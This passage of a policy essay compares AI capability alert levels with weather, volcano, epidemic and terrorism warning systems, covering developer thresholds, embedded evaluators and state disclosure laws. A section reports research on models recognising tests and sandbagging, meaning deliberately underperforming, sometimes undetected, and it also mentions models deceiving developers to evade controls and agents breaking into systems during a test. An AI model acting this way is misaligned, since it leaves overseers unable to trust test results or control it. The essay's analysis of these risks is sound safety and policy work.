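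Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making sure that models pursue the goals their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities.

The 14-day wait directly addresses the danger behind the threshold, because it stops a new model from helping to build its successor during that time. It also gives staff time to find problems before that work begins. The training delay may matter less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

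The public record doesn't establish that the delay was a response to the determination. Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down in September, when he named AI that builds the next generation of AI as his first concern. In the November essay, he presents the new measures as first steps towards laws he would like to see, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

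The determination may still have influenced him. In October, by Mowshowitz's reading of the first prospectus, Anthropic was unwilling to slow down alone and thought the whole industry would have to take part. By the end of November it was acting alone, at least for six weeks. METR's findings, the company's own forecasts and the needs of its security team could each help explain the change. Because Anthropic did not tie the delay to a stated trigger, other developers and governments can't tell which finding would lead it to delay again.

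## Who sets the level and how it comes down

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its automated-research threshold by July, but the official position changed only when Anthropic filed its own determination five days later. When a trigger depends on judgement, who applies it can matter as much as how it is worded.

A tornado forecaster in Norman has almost no personal stake in whether to issue a warning. The forecaster's salary is the same either way, and an unnecessary warning disrupts the people who stop work to take shelter. Forecasters have nothing to sell, but they do have a reputation to protect, which may be why they became more wary of false alarms after 2011.

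WHO's director-general has more reason to hesitate, because a declaration can reduce a member state's trade and tourism, and WHO relies on its members for money and outbreak reports. In July 2022, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although the emergency committee advising him had not reached a consensus. Outsiders could see that his decision differed from the advice, and they knew he was responsible for it.

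An AI developer declares a level for its own product and then pays for the response. It may also gain from the declaration, because a company that calls its model dangerously capable is advertising how capable it is. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these interests affected the decision, or whether either did.

### How volcano observatories choose a level

Volcano scientists have no product to protect either, but still find the decision difficult. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs five volcano observatories, which once had their own alert systems. According to *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018), the USGS replaced these in 2006 with two standard scales, one for ground hazards and one for aircraft, which ash can endanger far from the volcano.

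| Ground level | Aviation colour | State of the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity, with no eruption |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background level |
| Watch | Orange | Growing unrest that makes an eruption more likely, or an eruption that poses only limited hazards |
| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption that is imminent, under way or suspected |

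On this scale, an advisory ranks below a watch. Many people wrongly assume the same is true of weather alerts. The watch level covers both forecasts of an eruption and reports of a minor one. During a years-long eruption in Hawaii, the level stayed at watch for so long that people no longer learned anything new from it.

Scientists have to interpret the level descriptions, even though the descriptions look like triggers. In *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, Fearnley (2011) used interviews and visits at all five observatories between 2007 and 2009 to study how they do this. The scientist in charge, an experienced researcher who holds the post for three to five years, sets the level and usually seeks a consensus among the staff. In the early years of the observatory at Long Valley, California, the protocol reserved this decision for the director of the USGS, who might never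 have worked at a volcano observatory.

In 2008, Fearnley attended a meeting about whether to lower the alert level for Mount St Helens from advisory to normal. Almost all the staff of the local observatory took part, and university partners joined by telephone. Each group of specialists presented and interpreted its data, and the others questioned them. Nobody used a formula or a probability model. Many of the scientists thought the volcano was no longer active, but some data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge kept the level at advisory and planned to lower it after a month if nothing more happened.

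The observatories use numerical thresholds to alert a scientist. A magnitude 3 earthquake, for example, can set off an automatic alarm. The alarm doesn't change the public level, but it prompts the scientist on duty to check whether bad weather, a helicopter or faulty equipment could explain the signal.

The scientists gave Fearnley several reasons for resisting fixed criteria. A manager said that there was "no magical threshold" at which a volcano erupts. Each volcano behaves differently, so a reading that is alarming at one may be normal at another. One scientist compared the problem to predicting heart attacks, where a doctor may know what share of people will have one by a certain age but not whether a particular patient will. Different kinds of data may also disagree, so a rule based on only one could mislead.

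Discretion also lets scientists consider the consequences of an alert, although under the official rules they should consider only the volcano. Many airlines reroute flights at orange or red, which uses more fuel. Most observatories have to be staffed around the clock at orange. Emergency managers may have tied plans to a particular level, so a scientist may hesitate to declare that level if the planned response seems too drastic.

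In 1997, for example, the scientist in charge at Long Valley nearly raised the level to yellow a few days before a World Cup ski race on Mammoth Mountain, but waited a few hours, and the unrest subsided. The race was not the main reason for waiting, but the scientist acknowledged that such things inevitably influence the decision. Other scientists insisted they would raise the level to orange whenever the volcano required it, whatever the economic effects. The interviews show that scientists feel these pressures, but not how often the pressures change a level.

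In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale objects that alert levels wrongly imply that scientists can predict eruptions. Papale would have scientists give probabilities based only on the science and leave the social consequences to officials. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists can't entirely separate the science from its social consequences when advising people who must act, and recommend more discussion between scientists and officials.

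Papale is right that a probability would make the scientists' reasoning easier to check, and Fearnley's research shows why a level chosen by discussion needs a written explanation. But a mayor needs more than a probability to decide when to close a road. Scientists could publish the probability beside the level, as the Met Office publishes its grid.

AI companies have similar reasons not to tie levels to fixed test scores, since models differ and tests give conflicting results. The volcano observatories show that expert judgement can be a reasonable way to set a level, but also that even experts with nothing to sell consider the disruption an alert will cause. A developer's managers have much more to lose, so they are likely to feel that pressure more strongly.

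### The colour-coded terrorism scale

The United States introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It had five levels of terrorism risk: green (low), blue (general), yellow (significant), orange (high) and red (severe). The system started at yellow, and Deseret News' *Cut terror alerts to 3 levels, panel says* reported in 2009 that the country had never been below it, so green and blue had never been used nationally.

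The government raised the national level to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003 and lowered it within 10 to 30 days each time. It then began to target alerts at particular places or industries, such as financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington in August 2004. It used red once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from the United Kingdom. It also raised the level for other commercial flights to orange that month, and they were still at orange in November 2010.

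The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, a group of former officials, security experts and local leaders, reviewed the US colour-coded terrorism alert system in 2009. It found that leaders had relied on ad hoc practices to change the alert level. Nobody outside the government could work out what would change the level, and the system had no dedicated staff for a crisis. The task force recommended written criteria for issuing an alert and a procedure for applying them to new information.

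The public also had little to do when the colour changed. For yellow, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) advised people to prepare an emergency kit and a family plan, stay vigilant and report anything suspicious, all of which they could do on any day. *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (Schneier, 2009) argued that an alert which creates vague dread without giving people anything to do is ineffective, and even serves the terrorists' aim of keeping people afraid.

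The task force found that the system worked reasonably well for police forces, companies and local governments, which had made detailed plans for each level, although overly broad alerts cost them money. It failed mainly to inform the public, whose attitude the task force described as indifference at best and a disturbing lack of confidence at worst.

Even people close to the system could be unsure of the level. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), one council member thought New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been at orange since the 2001 attacks. The chair replied that most of the country was still at yellow, with aviation at orange.

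The task force considered the difficulty of lowering the level a central flaw and wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". Officials will face harsh criticism if they lower the level shortly before an attack, but probably not if they leave it too high for another month. The task force therefore proposed that any raised level should return to a normal level, "guarded", within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Anyone who wanted to continue the alert would have had to make the case for it.

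### Alerts with an expiry date

In 2011, the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes an elevated alert, for a credible threat whose timing and location are known only in general terms, and an imminent alert, for a credible, specific and impending threat or an attack in progress. The two are close to a watch and a warning. When neither is in force, the public has no colour level to interpret.

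An alert may name the region, type of transport or infrastructure under threat and recommend steps people can take. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* adds that each alert has a "sunset provision", an expected expiry date. Before that date, the secretary of homeland security can extend, change or cancel the alert if the information changes. Under the old system, an alert stayed in force until officials ended it.

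When the department revised the new system in December 2015, it had never issued an alert under it, because no threat had met the criteria. Those decisions may have been correct, but officials also wanted a way to tell the public about less specific dangers. The department therefore added bulletins, which describe general trends in terrorism and may recommend precautions. An AI watch could also go unused if it required a named model and a known date, because early evidence would often be less specific.

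### Evaluators inside AI companies

In AI, the developer usually declares the level, but some outsiders can now check its evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

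Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did in METR's November reviews. In return, METR is allowed to disclose that it made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers then know that the public evidence is incomplete, even if they can't judge what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, states that METR redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from marked exceptions. The most informative evidence therefore doesn't always have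 to be redacted, although the two projects examined different questions.

OpenAI adopted a more limited arrangement a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

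These projects could reveal serious problems, but they mainly concern how models behave, not how close they are to a capability threshold. An assessor might find that a model deceives its users but learn nothing about whether the next model could help make a weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

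Critics also doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that controls their access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges suggests that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

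This criticism applies more to evaluators' authority than to their candour. METR published its November findings even though they were uncomfortable for Anthropic, but it could not declare that the company had met the threshold or require it to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

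Governments have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they can combine test results with secret intelligence that a company or nonprofit may never see. But they have mostly worked under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither operates a public alert scale for AI capabilities. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

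### What developers must report by law

Several American states now require developers to report certain information. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

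Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control over a model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no one has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

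New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could reveal that a company had ignored its own thresholds, but they are too infrequent to serve as a warning when time horizons double in less than four months.

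The incident rules in California and New York cover events that have already happened, so they work like a doctor's report of a disease case rather than a tornado watch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, gives the reasoning behind the rules. It argues that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every harm, so governments need a way to learn about the harms that occur in practice.

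SB 53 also imposes some duties before an incident. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Of these, the internal-use summaries come closest to a duty to report an approaching threshold, because they can cover a model that the public has never seen. But developers file them on a schedule, so they are a form of monitoring. A developer that discovered in the first week of a quarter that it was close to a threshold could wait until the next summary to report it. When Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, that discovery alone was not a reportable incident under SB 53.

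The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk, even if the model hasn't met it yet. The rule uses computation because a developer can calculate it before training. A similar duty for capabilities would have to specify how confident the developer must be, since nobody can calculate in advance exactly what a model will be able to do.

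### Lowering an AI alert level

An expiry date alone would be a poor reason to lower the level for an existing AI model. A storm warning can expire because the storm moves away, but a model keeps its abilities for as long as somebody has a copy, and users may find ways to get more out of it. The developer would need to show that something had changed, and what could be lowered would depend on the change.

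A developer could withdraw an alert if better tests showed that the model never had the dangerous ability. WHO similarly removed the Kinshasa case from its Ebola statement after a second test came back negative. The evidence for withdrawing an alert should be at least as good as the evidence that raised the level. Otherwise a company could keep testing until one test failed to find the ability, then drop an expensive safeguard.

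Better safeguards, by contrast, reduce the risk without changing the ability. A flood wall similarly protects houses without lowering the reading on the river gauge. OpenAI applied this distinction when it released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards but continued to classify it as Critical. The US government used a similar distinction less explicitly in November 2004, when it lowered the alert for financial firms from orange to yellow. It cited the permanent protections that officials and companies had added since August, rather than evidence that terrorists were less interested in attacking the firms.

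A level that is lowered because of safeguards must be able to rise again if they fail. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively worsened its rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, though the risk remained "low". A government that had relaxed its own precautions because of the classifier would have been relying on a false assumption for most of a year. An alert scale could avoid this confusion by reporting a model's ability separately from the risk that remains after safeguards.

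A developer might also withdraw the model. If it runs the model only on its own computers, it can cut off every user within minutes, which reduces the immediate danger from misuse. It must still protect the weights from theft unless it deletes them. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies. Withdrawal also doesn't stop a competitor from building a similar model a few months later. An alert about one model could then end while a wider alert about the capability continued.

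Expiry dates suit a watch much better than a warning, because a watch is a forecast. A developer might announce that it expects to cross a threshold within six months. After six months, it would have to report that it had done so, renew the watch with reasons, or explain why the forecast was wrong. Without an expiry date, a watch could remain in force for years and become uninformative.

The default should also depend on who benefits from a change. Fearnley found that volcano scientists tend to raise the level quickly and keep it up longer than necessary, partly because they fear lowering it just before an eruption. Homeland security officials had a similar incentive to keep alerts in place, so the task force sensibly put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to prolong one. An AI developer has a reason to lower its level too soon, because it pays for safeguards and delays while the level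 stays high. The developer should therefore have to justify lowering the level, and someone outside the company should check the evidence first.

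## Where the comparison with storms and epidemics fails

An outside check on a developer's alert level can be no more reliable than the test results behind it. An AI test can influence both the company that runs it and the model that takes it, whereas scanning a storm with radar doesn't change the storm. AI also differs from storms and epidemics in several other ways, each of which weakens a particular part of an alert system.

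### Tests that influence what they measure

Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but such pressure is also awkward to admit about one's own employer.

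The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, because doing so automatically triggers fewer consequences. But as Williams and Freund note, the company still judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Many AI models can also tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, drawing on 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models, so the problem may well grow.

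These figures are closer to an upper limit than to normal behaviour, because the researchers asked the models directly. A model that can recognize a test may not think about being tested unless asked, and may not act differently if it does. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. METR was more worried about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's behavioural tests, which had missed some minor misconduct.

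The main worry with a capability threshold is that a model will deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured each model's score on a broad knowledge test, then told it what score to aim for. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such prompts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to.

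In both cases people had prompted the model to underperform, so the results show that models can do this, but not that any released model has hidden a dangerous capability on its own initiative. Still, they weaken the most useful inference in capability testing, that a model which fails an easy substitute for a dangerous task couldn't help with the real one, because that inference only holds if the model tried. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main challenges for testing because it erodes trust in some results.

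Epidemic surveillance has part of the same problem, since a government may hide an outbreak to avoid travel and trade bans. A microbe can also escape a test, although not on purpose. In 2006, Swedish researchers found a strain of chlamydia that some widely used tests missed because it lacked the piece of DNA those tests target. The strain had spread most in the counties that relied on them.

Health agencies have a check on concealment that AI evaluators mostly lack, because an infected traveller may turn up in another country's hospital, as two did in Kampala in May 2026. An ability that a company overlooks in an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company. This makes both the measurement and the trigger for a warning less reliable, since a low test score could mean a weak model, a lenient tester or a model that held back.

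### Alerts that nobody can score

The National Weather Service can check about 3,000 tornado warnings a year against what happened. An authority that warned of AI catastrophes would issue far fewer alerts, and the catastrophe that would confirm a warning might never happen.

Suppose the authority issued five alerts a year, each meant to signal a 1% chance of catastrophe. If that figure were correct, it should expect one catastrophe in 20 years. If the true chance were 5% per alert, the probability of 60 alerts passing without a catastrophe would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%. Twelve years of alerts without a catastrophe would therefore be only just enough to reject a chance five times the stated one. To reject the 1% figure with the same confidence, the authority would need about 300 alerts without a catastrophe, which would take 60 years.

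An alert can be correct even if no disaster follows. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

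Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that comparison. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models. Across 21 organizations, reports of the two most serious classes of flaw were also 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated, that the repairs worked or that few capable attackers tried, and an outside observer can't easily tell which.

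Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its biological safeguards. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after the company activated its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and couldn't make a good case that it was low. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

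A partial remedy is to forecast nearer events that somebody can check. An agency might give a probability that:

- a new model will pass a particular hacking test within six months
- a freely downloadable model will match today's best one within a year
- outside testers will find a way around a developer's safeguards before a set date.

Forecasters can grade such predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always said 50% would average 0.25, so people would have little reason to listen to an agency that couldn't get its average below 0.25 over several dozen forecasts.

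Someone other than the company would have to choose the events. Anthropic's early notices about its ASL-3 safeguards and its automated-research threshold both came true, but in each case Anthropic was predicting its own decision.

A good record of forecasting near events also doesn't test the last step, from those events to disaster. A forecaster may predict rainfall very well in a valley that has never flooded and still not know how much rain would flood it. Pandemics and large eruptions are rare too, and WHO has declared too few emergencies for anyone to calculate a meaningful false alarm ratio. But epidemiologists have studied past pandemics and know how a cluster of cases becomes an emergency. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe would have only arguments and smaller incidents, which makes it hard to know where to set the trigger for a warning.

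### Capabilities spread and rarely recede

Even after a developer withdraws a dangerous model, rivals may soon have a similar one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If that gap held for hacking, Chinese developers would match April's Mythos Preview by about November.

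For some tasks the delay may be shorter still. Epoch AI reports a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This suggests that withholding one model would not keep all of its abilities from the public. It doesn't show that the small models were equally dangerous, because recognizing a flaw that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

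The danger from an AI ability can still fall while the ability remains. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, a better hacking model can't use that flaw against them. WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023 partly because most people had some immunity by then, even though the virus was still circulating. An AI alert level could likewise track the gap between attack and defence instead of the ability alone.

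That gap may not stay closed, however. According to IAPS, the UK government believes that AI hacking capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that rate, a defence that took eight months to install would face capabilities four times as great as those it was designed for. Some dangers also have no equivalent of a software update. A government can vaccinate people against a known virus, but not against one that nobody has made yet. Officials might never have good grounds to lower the level for these dangers.

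### Climate as an alternative comparison

If the danger doesn't pass, a storm may be the wrong comparison. Nicklas Berild Lundblad, a policy researcher who also works at Google DeepMind, argues in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that governments should think of AI as a changing climate. A disappointing new model doesn't show that AI has stopped changing society, just as a cold summer day doesn't show that the planet is cooling. He wants regulators to take a long view and avoid legislating in response to each short-term change.

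Climate scientists describe what the world would be like after one, two or three degrees of warming. Lundblad would build similar scenarios from the share of jobs that AI displaces, the length of the tasks it can do on its own and changes in benchmark results. Governments could then try to limit the pace of change, for instance by capping the share of jobs lost in a given period. A permanent observatory would develop the scenarios and the policy options.

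Lundblad expects some readers to object that this treats technology as a force of nature, when people choose what to build. He replies that people have a lot of influence over how companies design and use AI today, but much less over its long-term course, especially once countries compete over it. It therefore makes sense to prepare for a range of outcomes.

The comparison with climate scenarios works well for gradual harms such as job losses, which if-then commitments handle badly, and it doesn't depend on the danger going away. It is weaker on speed, because climate scenarios cover decades and Lundblad writes that we have time to prepare, whereas METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double in less than four months. A degree also measures one physical quantity, while jobs, tasks and benchmarks have no common unit.

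A warming climate has made heat waves more common, but people still need weather services to warn them that one will arrive on Thursday. Similarly, an observatory could describe how the overall danger from AI was changing from year to year, but somebody would still have to announce that a particular model had raised it this week.

### A capability is not an event

A tornado on the ground is already a hazard when a spotter reports it, but a developer can report that a model has crossed a threshold even if nobody has done anything harmful with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a system's ability from its propensity, and notes that completing a task in a test reveals little about when the system would attempt it, how reliably it would succeed or whether its deployment would allow the harm.

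In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Mythos Preview performed significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. According to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, it was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, with no human defenders. A real bank would have alarms and staff to respond to them.

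Tornado forecasters look for several ingredients, including moist air near the ground, unstable air above it and winds that change with height. Harm from an AI model also depends on several conditions. Suppose that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. Suppose also that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a determined group will try to use it, a 5% chance that such a group will get past the safeguards and a 20% chance that it will then succeed. The risk for the year is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%. If thieves published the model's weights, the safeguards would no longer matter and the risk would rise twentyfold, to 2%, with no change in the model's capability.

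The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifier gap described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report affected conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The models could do the same things with the filters on or off, so a warning scale based only on capability would have stayed at the same level throughout.

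Some levels do respond to events. In its safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", explaining that it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The rating changed because of the models' behavior, not a new measurement of their capabilities.

In terms of harm, crossing a capability threshold is closer to favourable conditions for a tornado than to a tornado on the ground. Announcing it as a "warning" without explaining what the warning is about could easily mislead people. A developer may still be right to put its full safeguards in place at that point, since safeguards are one of the factors affecting harm that it controls.

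There can also be very few steps between a capability and a harmful event. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test needed no malicious user. A model that acts autonomously may not need an attacker to give it access or a reason to act, so a confirmed capability of this kind deserves a more urgent response than one that an attacker would still have to find and misuse.

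### When progress jumps

A watch is useful only if the danger builds slowly enough for somebody to notice it in time. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, tested that assumption. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

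Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws, into one index. It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A jump of that size would use up the nine-month buffer in the earlier example, which allowed three months between tests and six months to build safeguards. Suppose a model falls just short of the alert level. Its successor, tested three months later, would normally be three months of progress above that level. If the successor were also seven months ahead of trend, it would be ten months above the alert level and already past the threshold, so the developer would have to issue its watch and its warning on the same day. Even a three-month jump,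 the low end of Epoch AI's interval, would leave only three months to build safeguards that take six.

The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The best models had nearly mastered every suitable benchmark for finding flaws that Epoch AI could locate. The surge in reported flaws coincided with up to $100 million in free usage for Glasswing partners, so extra spending may explain much of it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

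Others dispute whether there was a jump in general ability. Ramez Naam argues, in an analysis described in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, that the model broke Anthropic's own trend but did not speed up progress across all developers, because Claude had previously lagged behind OpenAI's models. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, doubts that this analysis is meaningful. Naam's point is fair, but it concerns general ability. Epoch AI's hacking index, which covers several developers' models, still puts Mythos Preview well above the trend line.

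In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin is undecided on that question but notes that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. Multi-step attacks show how this can happen. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will finish a 32-step attack about 3% of the time (0.9<sup>32</sup>). A modest improvement to 97% per step would raise that to about 38%.

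Storms can also intensify suddenly. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm into a Category 5 hurricane in about a day before it struck Acapulco, and forecasters had not expected anything close to that. But satellites and aircraft detected the change within hours, whereas an outsider may learn about a new AI model only when its developer announces it.

Developers could narrow this difference by testing models during training. Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so an evaluation of that version would have recorded a smaller step than the one the public saw in April. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra also came while the model was still in development. More frequent tests can recover some of the lead time lost to a jump, though they can't make progress smooth.

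### Who can take shelter, and who causes the hazard

A family in a tornado's path can protect itself by going to the basement, but it could do almost nothing useful if it learned that an AI model could help design a virus. An alert that reached everyone could leave people as anxious and idle as the colour-coded terrorism scale did.

Alerts are still useful because some organizations can act on them. The partners in Project Glasswing used their early access to prepare, as a town uses the hours before a flood. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. If models like Mythos became widely available, software makers would also have to repair flaws much faster. For a biological threshold, a health agency could review its stocks of protective equipment, and companies that sell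 synthetic DNA could check orders more carefully. Most of the work after a WHO alert likewise falls to governments and hospitals, not the public.

A harder problem is that the organization best able to respond also created the hazard. This is partly an advantage, because a developer can withhold its model or stop training it, while a weather service cannot stop a storm. But it also gives people reason to doubt both the developer's alerts and its promises.

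Anthropic met the first kind of doubt in April, when it argued that defenders needed time with Mythos Preview before attackers could get it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, who had also criticized the terrorism scale, called the whole thing a marketing stunt. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review later supported much of the company's account. Without these outside measurements, people would have had to either trust a company that benefits from attention or ignore a real danger.

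The second doubt is about what the company will do, as the dispute over Anthropic's pause commitment showed. Karnofsky, replying to critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation, not through voluntary pauses. He also thinks that if one company slowed down while the evidence was still ambiguous, most people would see it as raising a false alarm.

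He may be right, but an alert system can't rely on a response that the responder may cancel when it becomes expensive. A dam owner is in a similar position, because it monitors its own dam, pays for repairs and has to warn the towns downstream. Governments inspect dams and can order the owner to lower the water, rather than relying on the owner's goodwill.

### Which differences better design could reduce

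| Difference | Could better design reduce it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have reasons not to find a danger | Largely, if outsiders apply the trigger and the first response is light | Outsiders still need the company's evidence |
| A capability is not an event | Largely, if alerts report ability, safeguards and incidents separately | Attackers' intentions remain hard to observe |
| The public can't take shelter | Partly, if alerts go to organizations with specific tasks | Most people depend on those organizations |
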